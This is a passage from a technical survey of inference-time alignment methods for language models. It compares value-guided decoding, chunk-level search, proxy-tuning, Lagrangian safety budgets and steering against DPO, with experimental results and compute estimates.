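Carleton and colleagues train explicit value models with an iterative algorithm designed to steadily improve the guided policy's reward minus KL penalty. They report a better Pareto front than two kinds of baseline. One fine-tunes a language model for each objective and then combines the models, and the other guides the frozen model with a single value model that takes the objective weights as an input. The first comparison changes both the kind of score and whether the language model was trained, so it can't show that explicit values are better than implicit ones. Adding separate values can also lead to the same mistake as in MOD if each is calculated as if the rest of the answer will serve its own objective.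 Values that are plain averages of reward over the reference model's answers don't have this problem, because the average of a weighted sum of rewards equals the weighted sum of their averages.

Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA) brings Safe RLHF's constraint to a frozen model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start with an explicit reward model r, an explicit cost model c and a budget τ for the average cost. They then look for the multiplier λ that makes the best use of the budget, and score each answer by r − λc. To find λ, they minimise

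G(λ) = E[β log E[exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)]] + λτ

The inner average is over the reference model's answers to a prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. The first term is the average soft value of a prompt when the reward is r − λc. The slope of G equals the budget minus the average cost of the optimal policy for that λ. This cost never increases as λ rises, so a binary search finds the λ at which it equals the budget.

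Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To be cautious, they resampled these data 10,000 times, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the resulting range. They then applied the score in best-of-20 sampling. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, where a lower cost means safer answers:

| Budget τ | Multiplier λ | Average cost reached |
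|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

A new budget requires only another search for λ. This multiplier rises steeply near the end because the frozen model rarely produces safer answers to choose from. The researchers fitted the cost model to comparisons alone, so a budget of −4 doesn't correspond to any particular share of harmful answers.

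The main comparison used 1,024 prompts, and public reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the responses. Among methods that left the model's weights unchanged, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. It was about as harmless as SafeDPO, which trains on safety-adjusted preference pairs, and more helpful. Safe RLHF did best overall. Three methods that used the combined score to guide the choice of individual tokens were less helpful than the starting model.

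GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of best-of-20 answers differed little whether the answers were chosen with no safety penalty, the calibrated penalty or a larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public models, so it may have been rating overall quality both times. The penalty's real effect may also be small, since the calibrated λ lowered the average cost only from −3.50 to −4.13.

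### Comparing the routes

The methods differ most clearly in what a developer has to do when someone asks for a new balance:

| Method | Trained in advance | For a new balance | Runs for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | One reward model per objective | Train a new policy | One policy |
| Safe RLHF | Reward model and cost model | Train a new policy | One policy |
| MODPO | A score for each objective in the margin | Train a new policy | One policy |
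| Weight merging | One policy per objective | Average the weights again | One merged policy |
| MOD | One policy per objective | Change the exponents | All the policies |
| MAVIS | One small value model per objective | Change the weights | Frozen model and value models |
| LARA with best-of-N | Reward model and cost model | Search for λ again | N answers and both scoring models |

Another option is to train one model that takes the objective weights as an input. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues do this in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* so that users can adjust the model at inference time. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a shared DPO model a separate output layer for each objective and combines the layers' outputs during generation. With equal weights, this gave more balanced results than MODPO,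 merged DPO models or DPO on the pooled pairs.

*MATO* (2026) compares methods on the overall quality of their answers and on how reliably those answers respond to changes in the weights. The researchers shifted the weight from helpfulness to humour in steps of 0.2. MORLHF, MOD and RiC, which trains one model to follow weights given in its prompt, produced smooth fronts with well-spaced points. They generally scored lower overall than methods that needed no training and described the desired balance in a prompt, but those prompt-based methods responded poorly to changes in the weights.

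*MATO* suggests that the trained methods scored lower because the test data differed from their training data. Its method, which adjusts the objectives' weights during decoding, had a much better Pareto front than the other training-free methods. A smooth front is weak evidence of good answers, and a high score at one setting doesn't show that users can control the balance between objectives.

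## Experiments that steer a frozen model with the same value functions

Steering allows a fairly direct comparison of explicit and implicit value functions, because only the value function and the way the system uses it can change the output. Two common methods are to adjust the probability of every next token, and to have the frozen model write several short continuations and keep the best. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained an implicit value function with DPO and an explicit one with FUDGE, then tested each with both methods. The implicit values generally worked better for adjusting single tokens, and the explicit values for choosing between continuations.

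### Reweighting the next token

Like MAVIS, token-wise guidance multiplies the frozen model's probability for each possible next token a by a factor that depends on the value of the resulting text:

π(a | s) ∝ π_base(a | s) · exp(g · V(s, a))

Here s is the prefix, π_base is the frozen model and g is the guidance strength. An explicit value function supplies V directly. With an implicit one, the factor comes from a tuned model and its reference model:

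π(a | s) ∝ π_base(a | s) · [π_tuned(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)]^g

The frozen model need not be the reference model. In most experiments it is a different and much larger model.

Suppose a frozen model is writing a film review, the aim is a positive one, and the text so far is "The film was". With g at 1, a small tuned model and its reference model change the probabilities of three possible next words as follows:

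| Next word | Frozen model | Small reference model | Small tuned model | Ratio | Guided model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.25 | 14% |
| fine | 30% | 40% | 40% | 1 | 32% |
| superb | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 54% |

When g is 2, the probability of "superb" rises to 79%. An explicit value function that scored the three continuations 0, 1.39 and 2.30 would give the same results.

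This procedure needs access to the frozen model's token probabilities, and the implicit version normally needs all three models to share a vocabulary. Scoring every possible next token with an explicit value function can take a lot of computation, so *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* scores only the tokens with the highest probability under the frozen model.

### Searching over chunks

Chunk-level beam search leaves the frozen model's sampling unchanged and uses the value function only to choose among the model's outputs. The search keeps W partial answers. In each round, the frozen model generates K continuations of L tokens for each partial answer, and the search keeps the W highest-scoring of the W × K candidates. When all the remaining answers are complete, it returns the one with the highest score. An explicit value function scores a partial answer directly, while an implicit one scores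 it by the summed log-ratio, log(π_tuned(y₁…y_t | x)/π_ref(y₁…y_t | x)).

Suppose W and K are both 2, and the first four chunks score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The search keeps the 0.9 and 0.7 chunks. The frozen model then extends the 0.9 chunk into partial answers that score 0.6 and 0.5, and the 0.7 chunk into partial answers that score 1.2 and 0.8. The search keeps the 1.2 and 0.8 answers and drops both extensions of the 0.9 chunk. If it had kept only the 0.9 chunk, its best partial answer would score 0.6.

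Best-of-N sampling is the special case where W = 1, K = N and each chunk is a whole answer. Shorter chunks let the system abandon a bad answer early. The score contains no KL penalty, but every chunk comes from the frozen model, so a small K limits how far the output can drift from that model. The procedure only requires the ability to sample text from the frozen model, and the value function can use a different vocabulary from the model's.

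Token-wise guidance requires a value function to distinguish between prefixes that differ only in their last token, whereas in chunk-level search the function ranks prefixes that may differ in 30 tokens or more.

### Implicit values one token at a time

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced emulated fine-tuning, which is token-wise guidance with implicit values and a strength of 1. One version steers the frozen 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model with the ratio of token probabilities between the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models. The tuned model doesn't have to come from DPO, because every tuned model is optimal for some implicit reward.

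One example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favours places over other kinds of answer, but doesn't favour the right city. The large base model gives a high probability to the right city, but also to the year of his birth. The ratio between the small models' probabilities makes the year much less likely, and the large model's probabilities then determine which city is chosen. Across three families of models, a larger pretrained model mainly improved factual accuracy, while a larger tuned model mainly improved helpfulness, with GPT-4 as the judge.

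The combined model only approximates the policy that would be optimal for the small models' implicit reward. Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities at each token, whereas the exact formula rescales them over all complete answers. The small models' soft values are also based on the possible endings under the small reference model, but the large frozen model supplies the endings.

Proxy-tuning uses the same formula. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model. Steering raised the large model's accuracy on school maths problems from 9.6% to 32.0%, while the small chat model alone scored 23.0%. On prompts containing hateful statements, the share of toxic continuations fell from 67.4% to zero.

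Steering a larger frozen model didn't always work better than using the small tuned model alone. Liu, Han and colleagues used a small model specialised in Python to steer frozen models of two sizes on two coding benchmarks, and the steered model beat the small one in only one of the four cases. They suggest that more general pretraining is of little use once a model has specialised.

Token-wise guidance can make even very unlikely tokens the most probable ones. When steered by a small maths model that had learned to write four hash symbols before its final answer, the frozen models did the same in over 99.7% of their answers. A shared vocabulary is also less necessary than it was. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines predictions for bytes instead of tokens, so a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models can steer Llama-3.1-8B. The steered model consistently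 outperformed both the frozen model and the small tuned one.

### Implicit values over chunks

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of implicit value to choose between chunks. The first two tasks were continuing film reviews positively and summarising Reddit posts, with a known reward standing in for human judgement. A pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters steered larger models.

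Token-wise guidance with a carefully chosen strength did best on sentiment, followed by chunk-level search, which was clearly ahead on summaries. Zhou, Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a single word, such as "hate" to "love", can be enough to change the sentiment, whereas a summary needs changes to longer passages. The best settings fit this explanation. Short chunks worked best for sentiment and chunks of intermediate length for summaries. With 16 candidates per round, keeping one partial answer worked best for sentiment, while keeping eight worked best for summaries.

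The next experiment used Zephyr-7B, a DPO model, and its reference model to steer chat models. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. Zephyr itself scored 13.20%.

| Frozen model | Unguided | Token-wise | Best-of-N | Chunk-level search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.08% | 9.05% | 13.11% | 13.65% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.18% | 15.54% | 17.57% | 19.10% |
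| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | not possible | 25.35% | 27.17% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.42% | not possible | 36.60% | 37.92% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.00% | not possible | 19.59% | 20.07% |

Chunk-level search improved all five models, including four that were already better than Zephyr, so a weak model can evidently help to choose between a stronger model's drafts. Token-wise guidance lowered both scores for the models with compatible vocabularies. Zhou, Liu and colleagues say it mostly interpolates between the weak and strong models, but interpolation can't explain why Llama-2-7b-chat got worse, since Zephyr scores higher than it does.

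### Explicit values in Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues tested their explicit prefix scorers with token-wise guidance and with a chunk-level search that kept one partial answer at a time. When the goal was more helpful and harmless dialogue, chunk-level search brought a large improvement, while token-wise guidance brought little. Chunks shorter than 32 tokens generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Best-of-N sampling performed better than chunk-level search.

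Token-wise guidance worked well when the only goal was to write longer answers, possibly because length depends heavily on one kind of decision, whether to produce the token that ends the answer. In the chunk-level version of this test, CD-Q with six candidates roughly matched best-of-50 sampling. FUDGE did worse, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that its much noisier length predictions were the reason.

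*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) trained a reward model on partial answers and got better results than Controlled Decoding or ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to each prefix. The resulting policy is a ratio of two different RLHF policies, so it isn't the optimum of a single RLHF objective.

### Integrated Value Guidance with a known reward

These studies used different models and training data, so they can't show whether the kind of value function or the procedure caused the difference in results. Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared combinations of the two directly. Their method, Integrated Value Guidance (IVG), uses implicit values to adjust each token and explicit values to choose between the resulting chunks.

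The experiments used the same sentiment and summarisation tasks as Zhou, Liu and colleagues. A public sentiment classifier supplied the known reward for film reviews, and a reward model built on Llama-2-7b supplied it for summaries. The researchers used these rewards to label preference pairs, then trained both value functions from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and steered GPT-2 models with 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The search kept four partial answers and generated four continuations of five tokens for each.

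In chunk-level search, explicit values greatly improved the results on both tasks, and implicit values helped less. In token-wise guidance, implicit values clearly improved sentiment, while explicit values made little difference. IVG had the highest reward on both tasks. Its lead may be slightly overstated because the researchers reported the best result from four guidance strengths, but they did the same for token-wise guidance.

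### Results on AlpacaEval 2

The researchers next steered four chat models on AlpacaEval 2, using two sets of value functions. In the Tulu set, the implicit values came from the public models tulu-2-dpo-7b and tulu-2-7b. The explicit values came from training on UltraFeedback with a strong public reward model, so the two value functions differed in more ways than one being implicit and the other explicit. The two value functions in the Ultra set match more closely, because the researchers trained both from Llama-2-7b on UltraFeedback.

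The search kept two partial answers, with two continuations of 30 tokens each. The table gives length-corrected win rates in per cent, with the Tulu result before the slash and the Ultra result after it:

| Guidance | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-70b-chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.04 | 16.93 | 19.51 | 25.58 |
| Implicit, token-wise | 10.09 / 11.53 | 16.07 / 17.85 | 19.62 / 19.64 | 25.32 / 25.11 |
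| Implicit, chunk-level | 11.96 / 12.36 | 18.57 / 18.20 | 22.77 / 22.78 | 28.62 / 28.76 |
| Implicit for both | 11.76 / 13.58 | 17.38 / 19.21 | 20.47 / 21.71 | 27.67 / 29.92 |
| Explicit, best-of-4 | 12.00 / 12.51 | 18.70 / 18.58 | 22.10 / 24.04 | 28.71 / 29.29 |
| Explicit, chunk-level | 13.76 / 13.31 | 19.32 / 19.82 | 27.50 / 26.78 | 32.49 / 31.57 |
| IVG (implicit token-wise, explicit chunk-level) | 16.46 / 15.92 | 20.72 / 21.69 | 26.51 / 26.46 | 33.75 / 29.99 |

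The most consistent result is that explicit values beat implicit values in chunk-level search, by 0.8 to 4.7 points across all eight comparisons. Even best-of-4 sampling with explicit values, which scores only finished answers, did about as well as chunk-level search with implicit values.

Steering single tokens with implicit values alone did little to improve the win rate. It lowered the win rate in three of the eight cases, once for Llama-2-70b-chat and twice for Mixtral. Only the Ultra values gave Llama-2 models a gain of more than 0.2 points.

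The researchers didn't measure win rates for explicit token-wise guidance because two reward models had already given it poor scores. On one of them, UltraRM, the unguided Mistral model averaged 2.05, and explicit token-wise guidance lowered this to −8.01 with the Tulu values and −0.85 with the Ultra values. The Llama-2 models' scores hardly changed. The guidance strengths were the best found for Llama-2-7b-chat, so a weaker setting might have prevented the large drop in Mistral's scores.

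Adding implicit token-wise guidance to explicit chunk-level search raised the win rate by 1.4 to 2.7 points in all four tests with Llama-2 models. With Mistral and Mixtral, it raised the win rate in only one of four. Both implicit value functions came from models in the Llama-2 family, so their reference models may have matched the Llama-2 chat models better. The choice of guidance strength may also have favoured Llama-2, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

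Length also affects the comparison on Mistral. Without the length correction, IVG beat explicit search alone, by 25.15% to 24.21% with the Tulu values and 23.60% to 22.23% with the Ultra values. IVG probably wrote longer answers that the judge rated higher. On Mixtral with the Ultra values, explicit search stayed ahead even without the correction.

Small differences in the table mean little, because with 805 prompts a win rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points if each comparison is either a win or a loss. The unguided score for Llama-2-70b-chat was 16.93% here but 16.18% in *Weak-to-Strong Search*. The advantage of explicit values in chunk-level search is convincing because it recurs across models and both sets of values. The evidence that implicit values are useful for single tokens is weaker and comes mainly from the sentiment task and the combined results on Llama-2.

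### Why the two kinds of value might differ

Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to explain these results. They suggest that sentiment depends on single words, while summaries depend on wider context. This helps to explain why the best procedure varies between tasks, but not why explicit and implicit values suit different procedures.

One possible cause is that the FUDGE loss gives every prefix of an answer the same target and never directly compares two possible next tokens. A single token usually changes the expected reward only slightly, and the network's errors can easily be larger than that change.

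Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. Scorers trained with the FUDGE loss tended to give nearly the same value to every token after the first few positions. The researchers changed the loss so that only the average of the values over an answer has to match its reward:

loss = [(1/T) Σ V_θ(x, y₁…y_t) − r(x, y)]², summed over t from 1 to T

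They used both losses for token-wise guidance of two small models, with 100 prompts each for safety and helpfulness. A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores better:

| Token-wise guidance | Qwen3-1.7B: safety | Qwen3-1.7B: helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B: safety | Llama-3.2-1B: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Ordinary reward model (ARGS) | −3.51 | −9.57 | −17.34 | −18.05 |
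| FUDGE loss | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
| New loss | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

The new loss did best in every column, but the FUDGE loss also improved on the unguided model each time. Explicit value functions can therefore steer a frozen model token by token, at least when the value model is as large as the frozen model. The reward model that scored the answers belongs to the same Skywork series as the one that labelled the training data, so the two may share some biases.

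Training with the new loss is not guaranteed to find the true value of each prefix, because many different sets of values have the same average. Similarly, an implicit reward can be divided among tokens in many ways without changing its total. The better results suggest that training nevertheless finds a useful set of values.

Errors can also accumulate when a system applies a value function hundreds of times. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, where an answer only has to avoid *c*. The ideal policy picks *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the value function's scores multiply the token probabilities, and it overrates every prefix that ends in *a* by 10%. The probability of picking *a* at each step then rises only from 50% to 52.4%, but a 400-token answer will contain about 210 *a*'s on average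 instead of 200. That shift is about one standard deviation, so the distribution of whole answers is noticeably wrong even though no single score is off by more than 10%.

Their other example may be more relevant to the difference between tokens and chunks. If a scorer reacts to each token one step late, it gives every possible next token the same score, and token-wise guidance has no effect. In a chunk of 30 tokens, the same delay would leave only the last token out of the score, so an explicit scorer with this delay could still be adequate for chunk-wise guidance.

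Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't grow with length if the approximate value function is the exact value function for some other reward. An implicit value function, the log-ratio of any tuned model to its reference model, meets this condition if the frozen model is that reference model. In most of the steering experiments the frozen model was a different one, so the proof doesn't cover them, although its result may hold approximately when the two models are similar.

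Implicit scores have a different weakness in chunk-level search, because they add up many small preferences for particular words. The text they score also comes from a model other than the reference model. Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones in most experiments on ranking unfamiliar answers, which fits their weaker results in chunk-level search. No experiment has yet tested these explanations against one another with matched value functions.

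Chunk-level search also limits the damage from scoring errors. Every candidate is ordinary text from the frozen model, so an error usually leads only to a worse choice among fluent passages. Token-wise guidance can build text that the frozen model would hardly ever write. Hu, Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by applying explicit values only where the frozen model was uncertain about the next token. Guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best balance of quality and computation.

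### Retraining explicit values on guided answers

Another way to improve explicit values is to train them on the kind of text that guidance produces. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (ACL, July 2026) does this with Iterative Value Refinement (IVR). Training usually ran for two rounds, first on the frozen model's own answers and then on guided ones, using the FUDGE loss and four answers per prompt.

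They tested IVR on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and on dialogue with an 8-billion-parameter one. The value functions had 1 billion parameters. With chunk-level search, the average rewards were roughly:

| Value function | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model (ARGS) | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | 2.7 |
| VAS, another explicit method | 4.15 | 2.7 |
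| IVR, first round only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| IVR, both rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

In summarisation, retraining on guided answers added only 0.05, less than the first round's lead over FUDGE. In dialogue it added 0.3, and a third round added little more. Distribution shift therefore seems to matter more in dialogue than in summarisation.

IVR helped with token-wise guidance too. In dialogue, it reached a reward of 1.75 at a KL divergence of 0.3, compared with about 1.5 for VAS and 1.3 for FUDGE. These rewards come from the kind of reward model used to train the value functions, so they could partly reflect its mistakes. But GPT-4 ranked the three methods in the same order, preferring IVR's dialogue to the frozen model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for VAS and 64.9% for FUDGE.

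On AlpacaEval 2, IVR raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to a length-controlled win rate of 26.0%, ahead of FUDGE and VAS. The same value function, trained on answers generated by the 3-billion-parameter model, also improved other models. It raised the average reward by 11.5 points for a 1-billion-parameter model and 12.8 for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 11.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

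Surprisingly, a value function trained on less safe answers was better at steering models towards safe ones. The researchers trained one value function on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on answers from a version without its safety training. When they steered the version without safety training against jailbreak prompts, its rate of safe answers rose from 65.3% to 81.0% with the first value function and to 86.2% with the second. The second also did better on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers suspect that the less safe answers were more varied and so gave the value function more to learn from, but they didn't test this.

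IVR can't find good answers that the frozen model would almost never write, because both procedures choose from continuations the model is likely to write. The steering experiments compared IVR only with other explicit value functions, so it remains unclear whether retraining would make explicit values as useful as implicit ones for single tokens, or whether IVG would improve if it used the retrained values to choose between chunks.

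## How steered models compare with trained ones

Most steering experiments measure how much a value function improves a frozen model. A developer choosing between steering and training also needs to know how the steered model compares with the same model after preference training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared Integrated Value Guidance (IVG) with fine-tuning only on models from the GPT-2 family, which have at most 1.5 billion parameters. They didn't fine-tune the larger chat models, in order to limit compute. Other researchers have compared steering with training on models of 7 billion parameters or more, and the better steering methods performed about as well as plain DPO.

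### Value Augmented Sampling

In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024), Han, Shenfeld and colleagues compared steered 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with versions trained by PPO and DPO. They sampled answers from the frozen model, scored them with a reward model and trained an explicit value function on the results. During generation, the value function scores only the most likely next tokens (20 in the summarisation test), and every other token gets the average of those scores.

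In summarisation, the researchers optimised separately for faithfulness to the article, coverage of its main ideas and conciseness. On average, GPT-4 preferred the steered model's summaries to PPO's in 60% of comparisons, and to those from best-of-128 sampling in 49%. When the goal was conciseness, PPO's summaries received a higher reward but GPT-4 still preferred the steered model's, so PPO had probably exploited the reward model.

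In dialogue, the steered Llama-2 model beat its DPO counterpart in 55% of GPT-4's comparisons on HH-RLHF. On MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations that neither method used for training, the starting model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and the steered model 4.29. PPO did badly in dialogue, even though the researchers tried three codebases and more than 20 hyperparameter settings.

Han and colleagues tuned each method separately, so they didn't neglect the baselines. But the comparison with DPO was still uneven, because DPO learned from a fixed set of preference pairs, while the value function learned from the model's own answers, labelled by a reward model. Its training was more like online DPO, which also uses the model's own answers and a reward model's labels.

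### GenARM and LLMdoctor

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, removed this difference by training the guide on the same pairs as DPO. The guide is a language model π_r, and its reward for an answer is simply the answer's log-probability, as in the token-wise scorer that Swamy and colleagues tested. It learns through the usual pairwise loss and then steers the frozen model:

π(a | s) ∝ π_base(a | s) · π_r(a | s)^g

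GenARM leaves out the reference model, so each step runs two models instead of three. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues prove that log-probabilities can express any preferences that an ordinary reward model can. But like emulated fine-tuning, GenARM works token by token, so it only approximates the optimal policy.

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) changes how the guide learns by training it on a reward for each token. To set these rewards, the method prompts the frozen model in two ways, once to be helpful and once to leave out critical information, and compares the probabilities that the model gives each token of a training answer under the two prompts. A token with a large difference gets a positive reward if the annotator chose the answer and a negative one if the annotator rejected it. All other tokens get zero.

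The GenARM and LLMdoctor studies both started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, used HH-RLHF for training, and tested on 300 prompts. GPT-4 judged the responses in the GenARM study, and GPT-4o judged those in the LLMdoctor study. The table gives each steered model's results against DPO. ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to prefixes, Transfer-Q writes a continuation for each possible next token before scoring it, and CARDS chooses among short segments.

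| Study | Steering method | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus half of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 26.9% |
| GenARM | Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 33.7% |
| GenARM | CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| GenARM | GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| LLMdoctor | GenARM | 49.6% | 5.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| LLMdoctor | LLMdoctor | 57.8% | 6.4% | 35.8% | 61.0% |

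The scores in the last column are based on 300 prompts, so their standard error is almost 3 points. GenARM's lead over DPO could therefore easily be due to chance, but LLMdoctor's larger lead is unlikely to be. LLMdoctor's score fell to 56.6% when the researchers let every token carry a reward, so part of its advantage comes from ignoring unimportant tokens.

In both studies, the researchers who proposed the steering method also trained the DPO baseline. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and gave DPO the same learning rate as their guide. They don't describe a search for better DPO settings. Shen and colleagues took the settings for their baselines from the original papers or tuned them on held-out data.

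GenARM's second test is more convincing because it used DPO models that other researchers had trained. Tulu 2 was available with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and each size came with and without DPO. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues trained one guide with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and used it to steer all three models without DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where every model was compared against the smallest model without DPO, steering beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, steering achieved a little over 70% of DPO's improvement. Steering also beat best-of-16 sampling with an ordinary reward model at every size.

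In a similar test, Shen and colleagues found that LLMdoctor closed the remaining gap, with a win rate of 82.5% at 70 billion parameters compared with 82.0% for DPO. That difference is well within the margin of error for 805 prompts.

These results show that steering a large model with a small guide can achieve much of the gain from training the large model, but the comparisons are weak. The Llama models used date from 2023, and none of the three studies compared steering with online DPO, which trains a model on its own fresh answers and usually does much better than plain DPO. A steered model that only matches plain DPO could therefore be well behind one trained with online DPO.

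### Compute per token

Training takes a lot of computation at the start, while steering adds computation to every token. The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Suppose a frozen model with 7 billion parameters is steered using a tuned model and a reference model of the same size. Each token then passes through 21 billion parameters, which triples the computation. Generating four candidates in parallel raises it to twelve times that of the frozen model alone. If the frozen model has 70 billion parameters, the same two smaller models add only a fifth, and four candidates bring the total to 4.8 times.

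The table shows the results of this rule for several set-ups, all with guides of 7 billion parameters. Its figures are for systems that store earlier computations, so each model processes each token only once.

| Set-up | Frozen 7B model | Frozen 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance, or a trained model | 1 | 1 |
| One guide on every token (GenARM) | 2 | 1.1 |
| Tuned–reference pair on every token | 3 | 1.2 |
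| Value function on 20 possible tokens at each step | 21 | 3 |
| Four candidates, explicit scorer on chunks | 8 | 4.4 |
| Four candidates, tuned–reference pair on every token | 12 | 4.8 |
| Four candidates, pair and explicit scorer (IVG) | 16 | 5.2 |

Value Augmented Sampling takes a lot of computation with a large value function, though still far less than best-of-128 sampling. A value function with 1 billion parameters would reduce the total for a 7-billion-parameter model from 21 times the computation of ordinary sampling to about 4 times. When Han and colleagues tried a value function of this size in dialogue, the steered model still beat the starting model 68% of the time, although larger value functions did better.

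Whether training is cheaper depends on how much text the model will generate:

break-even number of tokens = (cost of training the model − cost of training the guide) / extra cost per token

Shen and colleagues count 112,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF. If each pair contains 500 tokens, counting both answers and their prompts, one pass covers 56 million tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it, and DPO must also process it with a reference model, bringing the total to four times. One pass of DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes about as much computation as generating 224 million tokens with that model. Training a 7-billion-parameter guide in the same way takes a tenth as much, so steering initially saves the computation needed to generate about 202 million tokens with the larger model.

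Token-wise guidance with the pair adds 0.2 per token, so it uses up this saving after about 1 billion tokens, or 2 million answers of 500 tokens each. Using four candidates adds 3.8 per token and uses up the saving after about 53 million tokens, or about 106,000 such answers. A popular service would pass both totals quickly, but a research project might never reach even the lower one.

When the guide is as large as the frozen model, training the guide takes as much compute as training the model directly, and generating each token then takes more. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model with a new 7-billion-parameter guide makes economic sense only if the guide will also steer other models or if the developer can't change the model's weights.

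The estimate leaves out trial runs, hardware efficiency and memory. If both the model and the guide need ten trial runs to find good settings, the break-even point is ten times as far away. Hardware usually works less efficiently when it generates text token by token than when it trains on many tokens together, which favours training. Memory can matter more than either. Fine-tuning a large model requires room for gradients as well as weights, and Xu, Sehwag and colleagues write that training a 65-billion-parameter model was beyond their resources. They could still steer one with small guides.

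### Measured timings

Methods that need less computation are not always faster. Liu, Zhou and colleagues timed their methods on a single prompt with Llama-2-70b-chat. Chunk-level search with four candidates took only a little longer than ordinary generation. Token-wise guidance with a tuned–reference pair was noticeably slower, even though it needs much less computation.

The reason is probably that a graphics processor can work on four candidates at once, and an explicit scorer can read a finished chunk of 30 tokens in one pass. The tuned and reference models have to run again for every new token. Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that chunk-level search alone may be more efficient in practice. But the extra computation would matter more on a busy server, which has less spare capacity for parallel candidates.

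Xu, Sehwag and colleagues measured the time to generate 128 tokens when both the frozen model and the guide had 7 billion parameters. GenARM took 7.3 seconds, ARGS 7.7, CARDS 87.1 and Transfer-Q 130.5. The two slower methods generate text that they then discard.

Guidance also slows diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of an answer in a flexible order. *FastGuide* (2026) reports that guidance raised the reward by 0.6 to 1.0 points over unguided best-of-N sampling but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. Reusing earlier calculations made guided generation 2.8 to 4.4 times faster but lowered the reward by up to 0.75 points, which could cancel most of the gain from guidance.

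### Dependence on the frozen model

Best-of-N sampling and chunk-level search can only choose among texts that the frozen model writes. If the model gives a good answer with probability γ, then

k = (1/γ) · log(1/ε)

samples are enough for at least one good answer with probability 1 − ε, as Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. When γ is 10%, about 30 samples give a 95% chance of a good answer. When γ is 0.1%, the same chance takes about 3,000 samples.

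The system must also recognise the good answer. Hanneke and colleagues study how much a learner can find out from labelled samples when the true reward belongs to a known class and marks each answer as good or bad. A set of answer pairs can be labelled by choosing which answer in each pair is good and which is bad. If the class contains a matching reward for each possible labelling, labels on some pairs give no information about the others. They prove that reliable selection is learnable if and only if there is a limit to how large such a set of pairs can be.

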